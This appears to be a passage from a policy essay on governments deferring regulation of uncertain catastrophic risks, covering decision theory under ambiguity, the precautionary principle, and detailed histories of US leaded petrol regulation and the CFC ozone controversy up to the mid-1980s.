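# Waiting for evidence on catastrophic risks: cases of delayed regulation and their lessons for frontier technologies

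## What it means to defer regulation of an uncertain catastrophe

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. In September 1976 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences told the government that it would probably have to restrict the gases but could first take up to two years to gather better data, according to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*. The committee was recommending a deferral, which is a government's decision not to regulate yet, on the ground that it needs more evidence. This deferral was time-limited because the advice included a latest date for deciding, though federal agencies began to announce phase-outs within a month.

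An early warning is the first credible, public claim, based on evidence, that an activity may cause serious harm. Governments then have to decide how to respond before anyone can prove or refute the claim. They have faced this choice over leaded petrol, acid rain, the tsunami risk at a Japanese nuclear plant and the trade in financial derivatives, and they face it now over advanced artificial intelligence and high-risk biology. Some wait and regulate after part of the harm has already occurred or become unavoidable (belated action). Others restrict an activity at once and later learn that the warning was mistaken (a false alarm). No policy avoids both errors completely, since a government that waits less often will act on more false alarms.

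### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight restricted the word "risk" to uncertainty that people can measure. An insurer with records of many thousands of house fires can estimate roughly how many houses will burn next year, though not which ones. A government that has just received an early warning of a catastrophe seldom has such records, because the catastrophe has happened rarely or never.

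The standard illustration of the difference comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the player does not know the mix in the other. The player wins $100 for betting on the colour that comes out. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. But most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they also prefer the known urn when betting on black.

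No probabilities fit those answers. A player who prefers the known urn for both red and black must think each color has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, but the two chances have to add up to one. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and laboratory experiments have since found the same pattern many times. Many of the people he asked kept to their choices after thinking the contradiction through, including Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms of rational choice that the answers violate.

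People are reluctant to bet on the second urn because of ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not settle the probabilities and informed people can defend very different ones. Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the information. It can therefore stay high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the studies conflict or come from sources that nobody fully trusts. When players were first allowed to draw a sample of two or four balls from this urn, evenly split between the colours, they became only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. Anyone who proposes to wait for more research is assuming that it will be good and consistent enough to reduce ambiguity more than those small samples did.

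Deep uncertainty is ambiguity that extends to which outcomes are possible and which model of the world is right. In the urn example, the player no longer knows that every ball is red or black. The chemists who advised the Academy in 1976 estimated that between 2 and 20 percent of ozone would eventually be lost, but Physics Today reported that this range did not account for chemical reactions that nobody had yet recognised. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses a wider definition that also includes disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes, which further measurement may never settle.

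Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for anyone who makes policy. An official who chooses among climate policies, including doing nothing, is in effect betting on how likely the harm is. Similarly, people may insist that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but by going to work they act as if the chance were negligible.

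This argument seems right to treat waiting as a choice with stakes like any other, but it is weaker as a defence of numerical probabilities. Ellsberg's players also had to choose, and no set of probabilities is consistent with their choices. Even when an analyst can work out the probability that a decision implies, it may have little evidence behind it. Phillips-Robins allows for some of this, and asks agencies to add a written, qualitative case to any calculation that relies on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

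### Catastrophe, irreversibility and the value of waiting

A catastrophic risk is a possible harm so large or lasting that a society could not readily absorb or repair it. Phillips-Robins uses the term more narrowly, for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. A US statute (GovInfo) defines global catastrophic risk by events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and treats human extinction separately as existential risk. Covid-19 meets Phillips-Robins's definition, but a reactor accident or a banking crisis would normally meet neither of these two. The broader definition suits the history of regulation better, because officials who worried about smaller disasters, such as a tsunami or a market collapse, also could not safely wait to learn from the first failure.

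A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, and regulation can cause irreversible harm too. Nobody can recall a gas that has dispersed into the atmosphere. But if a government closes an industry because of a warning that turns out to be mistaken, it cannot always bring the industry back once the skilled workers have left.

Delay can also make later regulation harder. Emilio Daddario, who directed the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, told Physics Today in 1976 that a technology can look good at first, but its side effects become more difficult to deal with as it becomes part of ordinary life and the economic interests behind it grow. A government that waits two years may learn more about the hazard but lose some of its power to control it.

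The option value of waiting is what a government gains by postponing a choice that is hard to reverse until it knows more. Waiting has this value only if better information is likely to arrive and could change the decision, and if the harm done in the meantime is small. The Academy's advisers thought they could meet these conditions. They expected two years of vigorous research to narrow the known uncertainty in their ozone forecast from a tenfold range to a fourfold or fivefold one. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* gives the committee's estimate that halving the use of the gases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1 percent. When it is the harm that is irreversible, the same reasoning favours acting early, because a restriction that a government can lift later keeps more options open than a harm it cannot repair. Economists have built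 formal models of both situations.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for such decisions is the precautionary principle, most famously worded in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty shall ...".

That wording rules out the simplest excuse for deferral but leaves several others. A government may still wait because it doubts that the damage would be serious or that the available measure is worth its cost, and it may lack evidence on exactly those points. The advice of 1976 would arguably have passed the Rio test, because the committee did not ask for full certainty. It argued that a short delay would do little harm and would lead to better information.

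Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty versions of the precautionary principle, not all compatible with one another. The weak versions, including the Rio Declaration's, hold only that a lack of decisive proof is no reason to refuse to regulate. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this a truism, but a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until "we are sure" that the problem is real.

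Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Environmentalists, scientists, lawyers and officials who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent of a hazardous activity, not the public, should have to make the case for its safety. Sunstein objects that every option, including doing nothing, carries some danger, so a rule against creating danger forbids them all. Phillips-Robins gives the example of research on novel pathogens, which might supply the tools to stop the next pandemic or might cause it.

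Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that critics have mistaken a presumption for a ban. Sachs defines the principle as a presumption in favour of regulating an activity that poses a serious threat, even when scientists do not fully understand the threat. The activity's proponent can overcome the presumption, for example by showing that the benefits exceed the costs. American law already treats new medicines this way without paralysing the drug industry. The reply works well for products that arrive one at a time from an identifiable maker, but less well where holding an activity back would expose people to a comparable danger. Sachs does not propose the principle for every risk.

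Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. A chemical stayed on the market as long as nobody had the data, so its maker had little reason to produce them. A drug company, by contrast, has a strong reason to produce data because it cannot sell a drug without them. How long regulation is deferred may therefore depend a good deal on who loses money while the question stays open.

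Governments also have options between full regulation and none. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A government that defers controls can meanwhile adopt an evidence-generating measure, a rule whose main purpose is to reveal how large a risk is, such as a duty to test, report or monitor.

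### What deferral is not

An unregulated hazard looks much the same whatever the government's reason for not regulating it. The lack of a rule is a deferral only if the government was waiting for more evidence, and three other reasons are common.

Deferring regulation means waiting for evidence about a risk that someone has already warned about, which differs from not knowing about the risk or deciding that it is acceptable. Governments that allowed chlorofluorocarbons in the 1960s were not deferring regulation, because nobody had yet warned about the ozone layer. An agency may also estimate a danger, compare it with the benefits of the activity and let the activity continue, with no plan to look again. That decision can be wrong, but the agency is not waiting for evidence. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies round small and uncertain risks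 of disaster down to zero.

The last is a refusal to act on settled evidence, which describes much of the history of asbestos and tobacco. British factory inspectors documented scarred lungs among asbestos workers in 1930. The epidemiologist Richard Doll tied asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and doctors in South Africa tied it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, in 1960. Britain did not ban the most common form until 1999. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that cigarettes cause the disease in men. Congress ordered warning labels the next year but did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products until 2009. Early in both cases, there were honest doubts about whether the product killed people. In the later decades that was no longer the main question, and money, jobs, habit and votes stood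 in the way of regulation.

Grouping such cases with true deferrals would make waiting for evidence look worse than it is, since governments already had the evidence and still held back. The two are not always easy to tell apart. Ambiguity depends partly on whether experts agree, so an industry can make a settled question look open by paying for a few dissenting studies. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the cigarette companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking. An official who cites "scientific uncertainty" in such a case may be sincere, or may be repeating a claim that the industry paid for.

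### Judging a delay fairly

To compare one delay with another, it helps to ask the same four questions about each:

- What did people know at the time?
- What reason did the government give for waiting?
- What did the government, or anyone else, do to obtain the missing evidence?
- What ended the wait?

Answers to the first question have to come from documents written before the outcome, not from witnesses' later recollections. The stated reason for waiting matters because it can be checked against conduct. If a ministry says it needs a particular measurement but funds no one to take it, that need was probably not the real reason. A wait may end because the evidence arrived, but also because of a disaster, a lawsuit, a change of government or the invention of a cheap substitute. The wait can be credited with doing what its defenders promised only if evidence arrived and influenced the decision.

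Requiring older documents guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975. Volunteers read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. When Fischhoff told volunteers that a given outcome was the true one, they rated it more likely than those he had told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Members of a disaster inquiry are in the same position. They read the one memo that gave the right warning, knowing that it was right, and rarely read the memos about dangers that never materialised.

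Even without that bias, a bad outcome does not by itself show that the decision was bad. Phillips-Robins imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve a new heart drug that has passed its trials and will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but that carries a 0.001 percent chance of a grave long-term effect that the trials missed. Suppose the effect would injure five million people. The expected number of injuries is then fifty, so approval is clearly the better choice. If the regulator approves the drug and the effect then appears, the approval was still reasonable given what the regulator knew. It would not have been reasonable if a cheap further test would have found the problem and nobody ran it. Similarly, a regulator who approves a drug without reading the trial results has decided badly even if the drug harms no one.

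## Leaded petrol in the United States, 1922 to 1996

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and other engineers at General Motors found that two or three grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped an engine from knocking. Knock, the noise of fuel burning too fast in the cylinder, had kept carmakers from raising the compression of their engines to get more power from the same fuel. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl.

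### Warnings and deaths

The previous October, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, had warned the Assistant Surgeon General that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". Clark reported several bad poisonings in early production and expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'gift of God'?*). The Assistant Surgeon General wanted experiments. The director whose division would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He proposed to rely on the industry for data. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked the chemical company DuPont about the risk to the public, Midgley answered that his colleagues had considered it seriously but had "no actual experimental data". Midgley spent that winter recovering from lead poisoning (Kovarik,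 1993, *The Ethyl Controversy*).

Cumming later explained in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) that the service had no money for a study. The US Bureau of Mines therefore tested exhaust fumes on animals, and General Motors paid for the tests. By the summer of 1924, the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

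In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers in a unit at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died and 35 others fell ill, many with tremors and hallucinations. Kovarik counts 17 deaths at three sites between 1923 and 1925. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died, and reported no danger to the public from exhaust. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate.

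The dead men had handled the concentrated liquid, so their deaths were little evidence of how traces of lead in exhaust would affect a city over decades. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, addressed that question in a speech to safety engineers in April 1925, predicting that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

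Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming brought 87 people from industry, labour, universities and government to a conference in Washington. He told them that no federal law let his service control the shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities had that power. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the health statistics of large cities would justify a ban. But Henderson said that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. If he was even roughly right, statistics that showed no harm were weak evidence of safety. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, accepted that a factory might control the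 danger but asked how anyone could control a whole country.

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their inquiry entirely from public funds, and have their answer by the following January if possible. Because the fuel stayed off the market in the meantime, the company rather than the public bore most of the burden of waiting for an answer.

### The study of 252 men

Some customers in Ohio still had stocks of the additive and kept using it, so the Surgeon General's committee (1926) could compare men who worked with leaded petrol to men in similar jobs who did not. James Leake of the Public Health Service ran the study in Dayton and Cincinnati in the autumn of 1925. It covered 252 men in five groups. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The doctors who examined him, and the laboratory staff in Washington, did not know which group he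 belonged to.

The examiners relied mainly on two measures. The lead in a man's faeces, in milligrams per gram of ash, indicated how much he was taking in. The number of stippled red cells, which have dark specks, could indicate that lead was affecting his blood. The examiners also tested the strength of the forearm muscles, which severe lead poisoning weakens, but learned almost nothing from it. The table below combines the committee's lead measurements with the blood counts in a December draft that Kovarik reproduces.

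| Group | Men | Over 0.3 mg of lead | Definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% | 12% |
| B: drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% | 12% |
| C: garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% | 24% |
| D: garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% | 46% |
| E: workers in lead-dust industries | 61 | 83% | 93% |

The committee found no difference between drivers who used leaded petrol and drivers who did not. Among garage workers, roughly 26 of the 57 who handled leaded petrol had stippled blood cells, compared with 5 of the 21 who did not. Chance could account for part of that difference, but the men who handled leaded petrol also had more lead in their faeces, and the levels were higher among those with the most exposure. The committee concluded that these men were probably beginning to store lead in their bodies. None had recognisable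 symptoms of lead poisoning. Some men in group E did, which showed that the examiners could detect poisoning when it was present.

The study was careful for its size and could have detected a fuel that quickly made mechanics ill. Its main weakness was its small sample. If leaded petrol had poisoned one such worker in 200 within two years, there would have been about a 50 percent chance of finding no cases among the 134 exposed men. The median exposure was also only about two years, and lead was already known to be a slow, cumulative poison. Kovarik adds that four petrol samples from filling stations near the study site contained 55 to 75 percent less lead than expected, so some of the men may have been exposed to less lead than the investigators assumed.

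All 252 subjects were employed adult men. The study included no children, though a doctor in Australia had traced childhood lead poisoning to house paint as early as 1904, and the examiners did not test for subtle mental effects. No study in Ohio in 1925 could reproduce conditions in a country where almost every car burned leaded petrol. Americans used about 700,000 pounds of tetraethyl lead in 1924 and 510 million pounds in 1956.

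The committee reported on 17 January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled it. It warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those in the study, and that even the slight storage of lead in the garage workers might in time poison susceptible people or cause less obvious chronic disease. The committee therefore held that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

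### The research that did not happen

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations another committee of the service had recommended 33 years earlier. State health officers approved the proposed safety regulations in May 1926 and Ethyl agreed to follow them voluntarily, but no state made them law. The limit on the additive, about 3 cubic centimetres per gallon, came from commercial practice at the time and had no basis in health research.

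Ethyl had prompted the 1959 review by asking to raise that limit. The new committee wrote that it could not give a conclusive answer without more medical data, and that it could have decided more objectively if lead in people's bodies had been measured since 1926. It also noted that some authorities thought the population was already close to the tolerable limit. But it concluded that the available data did not indicate a significant increase in the hazard from raising the limit to 4 cubic centimetres. It advised the industry to proceed gradually and asked once more for the missing studies. Ethyl Corporation (1959) then told its American customers that they could use up to 4 cubic centimetres.

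Research on lead continued after 1926, but the industry paid for most of it. Robert Kehoe, a medical consultant to Ethyl, directed the work at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the makers of the additive should fund further studies instead of the taxpayer, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. From 1937 his laboratory gave volunteers measured doses of lead to swallow, some for as long as four years, and recorded how much they retained and excreted. Later volunteers breathed air containing lead. According to Kehoe's *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment*, written in about 1966, only the manufacturers funded these experiments until 1962.

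Kehoe concluded that people had always taken in some lead, that the body excreted most of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold far above ordinary exposure. In the statement he wrote that research had moved the problem out of "the realm of urgency". He defended the funding on the grounds that public laboratories in the field had barely existed in the 1920s, and he thought it fair that a manufacturer should pay to learn whether its product was dangerous. The principle is reasonable, but Ethyl, unlike the maker of a new drug, was already selling its product, and no regulator could demand an answer. The experiments tested how healthy adults handled lead, so they could not establish a safe level for young children.

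The strongest challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had measured traces of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, and had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about a hundred times as much lead as people would naturally have. Later measurements of polar ice showed that lead deposits rose as industry grew, and then as the use of leaded petrol grew.

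Patterson's argument exposed a flaw in the older studies, which compared more exposed people with less exposed ones. If everyone is contaminated, such a comparison will understate the harm. Kehoe had treated the lead found in ordinary people as normal, but a typical level was not necessarily a natural one. The 1926 committee had faced the same problem and could not resolve it. It found lead in the faeces of laboratory staff with no known exposure and treated the amount as a possible baseline.

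### Regulation after 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. It also set limits on other exhaust gases, which carmakers planned to meet with catalytic converters. Lead quickly ruins these converters, and when General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit them, it said that petrol would have to be unleaded (Wilson and Horrocks 2008, *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*). The EPA therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars. The lead industry thus lost much of its future market because of a device introduced to reduce other pollutants rather than to prevent lead poisoning.

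A separate rule to protect health was much harder to achieve. Bridbord and Hanson, the two young officials who drafted it, describe the process in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). They wanted to cut emissions from older cars sooner and to prevent carmakers from designing a clean engine that still ran on leaded fuel. Their first proposal, in February 1972, aimed to keep lead in city air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. Critics pointed out that studies linking air lead to blood lead had not separated petrol from paint and other sources. The agency put seven questions to scientists and issued a new proposal in January 1973, this time arguing that lead from exhaust settled in the dirt and dust that small children swallow. It left out Patterson's work, partly because nobody could use his findings to set a limit on lead in petrol,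 and partly because it feared that a successful court challenge to them would bring down the whole rule.

Other parts of the government opposed the proposal. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Refiners predicted that as many as 50 refineries would close, though Bridbord and Hanson say only one small, old one did, purportedly because of the rules. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, forced a decision. On 28 October 1973 a federal appeals court gave the EPA 30 days to decide. On 6 December, during the Arab oil embargo, the agency issued a rule meant to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent by 1980.

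The manufacturers sued, and in January 1975 a panel of three judges set the rule aside. The full appeals court in Washington restored it in March 1976 by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The main question was whether "will endanger" required proof that lead from petrol had already harmed people. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that it did not, because to endanger someone is to threaten them with harm. He reasoned that an agency that had to wait for certainty would often be unable to prevent injuries, and that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify action. The agency still needed evidence and a reasoned explanation, and the dissenters thought the EPA had too little of either. In 1977 Congress wrote the majority's approach into the statute, which now covers emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

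The EPA sharply tightened the limit on lead in petrol from January 1986, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### The harm

Between 1976 and 1980, lead levels in American children's blood fell in parallel with the lead in petrol. About 88 percent of children aged one to five had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in those years. By 1999 to 2002, fewer than 2 percent did. Controls on lead in paint and food contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the change to petrol, and studies on six continents found the same close relationship between lead in petrol and lead in blood.

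The fall in blood lead also made better research possible. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse in the classroom. But researchers could hardly study the effects of lower doses while virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Some of the evidence governments had been waiting for therefore became available only after they had acted.

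The best-known estimate of the total damage in the United States comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), by Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben. They calculated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 points per person on average. The figure covers lead from all sources, including paint. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier children's exposure from petrol sales. They also had to assume that the link between lead and IQ found in a few groups of children is causal and applies to the whole population.

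The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes how lead also damages the heart and kidneys of adults. Kovarik cites a United Nations assessment that put the worldwide toll at close to 1.1 million deaths and $2.4 trillion a year. Researchers extrapolate such figures from countries with good data, and published estimates of the financial cost alone range from $1 trillion to $6 trillion. It is reasonable to be confident that the harm was very large, but not that any single total is correct.

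### Did the committee decide reasonably?

C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, a member of the 1926 committee, wrote soon afterwards that he did not see how things could have gone differently. There is a serious case that the committee's decision was sound. It had seven months and no power to prohibit anything. It ran a controlled study, reported the results that worried it as well as those that did not, and described the kind of harm it might be missing. On this view, the failure came later, when the Public Health Service did not do the research.

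That seems right about the scientific findings, but less so about the advice. The committee could have recommended something between a permanent ban and letting sales resume everywhere, such as limiting the fuel to a few regions while research continued, or allowing it for a fixed period, with permission lapsing unless there were new results. It had reason to consider such conditions, because it knew that lead accumulates, had just found more of it in the most exposed men, and expected the fuel to spread. At a meeting in December, David Edsall of Harvard had objected that the committee would be "presenting a half-baked report" if it didn't study the effects on other people.

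More caution would probably also have cost less than the industry claimed. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that no other material could prevent engine knock. Yet that September Howard wrote privately to a colleague that petrol blended with benzol, a coal product, equalled or beat Ethyl at preventing it. Benzol had its own health risks. Winslow wanted the report to recommend a search for less poisonous additives, but the other members voted him down.

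The first committee asked for research but did not make the sale of the fuel depend on it. Once sales resumed, the company lost nothing if the government never did the work. The committee's members could not have known that the research would lapse for a generation, so the officials who let it lapse deserve more of the blame. The 1959 committee is harder to excuse, because it knew that the first request had failed and said that it lacked the data for a conclusive answer, yet still accepted more lead in the fuel while only requesting research again.

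## Spray-can gases and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

Thomas Midgley, who had found that lead stopped engine knock, also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. The new gases did not burn, had no smell, were barely toxic and hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers later used them to push hair spray, deodorant and insecticide out of cans. World use grew by about 10 percent a year until 1974, and Americans accounted for about half of it.

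### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs nearly all of the ultraviolet light that would harm living things. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs would thin this layer in four steps:

1. CFCs do not react with other substances near the ground or dissolve in rain, so they build up in the air.
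2. Over the years they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to start again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine comes out of the last step unchanged, so it can react again. Resources estimates that one atom can destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules. A reaction with methane eventually turns the chlorine into hydrogen chloride, which is harmless to ozone, but another reaction can free the chlorine again.

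Within about a year, atmospheric measurements had confirmed most of this chain. According to *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Schulz, 1975), the evidence that CFCs broke up in the stratosphere and that ozone was lost still came only from laboratory work.

Nobody could yet measure a loss of ozone. Scientists estimated that past releases had removed about 0.5 percent of the world's ozone, while natural swings could reach 5 percent in either direction. At middle latitudes the daily swings were as large as 25 percent, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977). The failure to detect a loss was therefore no evidence against the theory. Waiting for a clearly measurable loss would have taken a very long time, because the predicted loss after another 50 years was only 3.5 percent. By then the air would have held far more of the gases,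 which would have continued to destroy ozone for decades after people stopped releasing them.

### Waiting for the Academy

In the autumn of 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that had sued over lead, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC aerosols immediately. The commission put off its answer because a federal task force was studying the question. In mid-1975 the task force, drawn from 13 agencies, recommended that agencies begin writing restrictions if a National Academy of Sciences study then under way confirmed the danger. It suggested January 1978 as a target date.

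Yet the task force had made a good case against waiting. As Schulz recounts, it reasoned that when a harm takes decades to appear, public concern is a poor guide to the size of the risk, and the people who enjoy the product may not be the ones who suffer. By the time anyone can measure the damage, much more will follow. A decision-maker with a well-founded theory might therefore "not be able to wait for the measurement of the effect". Schulz struggled to see why the task force then waited for the Academy, which would review existing research without doing its own experiments. He suspected a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that wanted proof.

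The wait was more useful than Schulz expected. During it, Rowland, Molina and a colleague found that ultraviolet light breaks down chlorine nitrate, a compound that keeps chlorine from destroying ozone, less readily than chemists had assumed. Including chlorine nitrate in the calculations cut the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.85, according to Physics Today's *Fluorocarbon decision*, although nobody had yet shown that the compound was present in the atmosphere.

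The Academy's advice came in two reports in September 1976. Its atmospheric chemists estimated an eventual ozone loss of 2 to 20 percent, most likely about 7 percent, if releases continued at the 1973 rate. The committee that advised the government, led by the statistician John Tukey, meant its two-year delay before regulation as a maximum. It wanted selective restrictions to begin earlier if the data improved before then and a loss of more than a few percent still looked like a major possibility. According to Physics Today, Tukey contrasted this with the position of the CFC industry, which wanted two years without regulation in any case.

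The committee estimated that a two-year delay would reduce ozone by at most one-sixth of 1 percent. A rough calculation is consistent with this. At the 1973 rate of release, the gases would at first remove about 0.1 percent of the ozone each year. Halving releases would prevent about half of that loss, so waiting two years to do it would remove about 0.1 percent more ozone. The committee expected the delay to cause perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

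### The American ban and the British reply

The federal task force met again on 21 September 1976 and unanimously urged agencies to start writing rules. Within weeks the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFCs in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and the EPA announced a phase-out in pesticides. In November the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted the petition that NRDC had filed two years earlier. The three agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in March 1978, though manufacturers could still use them in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

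In practice, the agencies mostly followed the advice to wait, though they seemed to be ignoring it. The rules took about 18 months to write, so an agency that started at once would finish shortly before the committee's deadline. Research continued in the meantime. NASA had promised a new assessment by September 1977, and Hudson (1977), in *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere*, used the Academy's chemistry report as the starting point for that assessment. The agencies could still have dropped their proposals if the new results had overturned the theory, so they kept most of the option value of waiting without losing the two years.

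The ban was also easier because it covered something people could easily do without. Antiperspirants, deodorants and hair products accounted for over half of the world's CFC releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1 percent. The alternatives had faults: hydrocarbon propellants catch fire, compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties, and pumps spray unevenly. But hydrocarbons were cheaper than CFCs, and bad publicity had already begun to reduce American use. That reduction alone cut world use by about 15 percent in 1975.

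The British government drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. When a member of Parliament asked whether it would ban the sprays, Denis Howell, a minister at the Department of the Environment, replied that he saw no need for regulation in Britain. He said that the Academy wanted further research and that this "accords closely with our own position". He also said in the written answer in Hansard (1976) that the Americans had begun preparing rules because their regulatory system took so long to produce them.

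Howell was right that the Academy had asked for more research, but he left out its two-year limit and its view that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time". Omitting the limit made the Academy's advice to wait briefly look like support for an indefinite delay. In 1980, the European Community froze production capacity for the two main CFCs and required members to cut aerosol use by 30 percent from its 1976 level, which was much weaker than the American ban.

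### The second deferral, 1980 to 1986

The American ban did not cover refrigerators, car air conditioners, plastic foams or solvents for cleaning electronic parts. By the mid-1980s, growth in these uses had largely offset the worldwide fall in aerosol use. In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering wider controls. It called continued emissions "a significant and increasing threat" to health and the environment, and substantial reductions "the only acceptable long-term strategy", but did not pursue the proposal. Two State Department lawyers, Colson and Kennedy (1987), later reminded their superiors of these statements in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*.

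The EPA explained that newer research had made the science in its notice out of date, which was true. In 1979 the Academy had raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to about 16 percent. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in February 1984, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The European Commission (1980) noted that a British model gave losses of 6 to 22 percent, depending on the assumed speed at which air mixes upwards. Other human emissions, such as carbon dioxide, also appeared to offset some of the loss.

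The falling estimates gave officials an honest reason to hesitate. But the Academy's central estimate had more than doubled once and more than halved twice in eight years, so there was little reason to expect the latest figure to last. The EPA had concluded in 1980 that the danger justified large reductions. It did not withdraw that judgement, but it also did not act on it or set a date for deciding whether to act.

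NRDC sued the EPA in November 1984. In 1977, when Congress wrote the test for fuel additives after the litigation over lead, it had also told the EPA to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere if the effect could endanger health. NRDC argued that the EPA's 1980 notice amounted to a finding that this test was met, so the agency had to regulate. The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a judge ordered the EPA to issue final rules, or a final decision not to regulate, by November 1987. The order left the decision to the EPA but prevented the agency from deferring it indefinitely. The parties later moved the deadline to August 1988.

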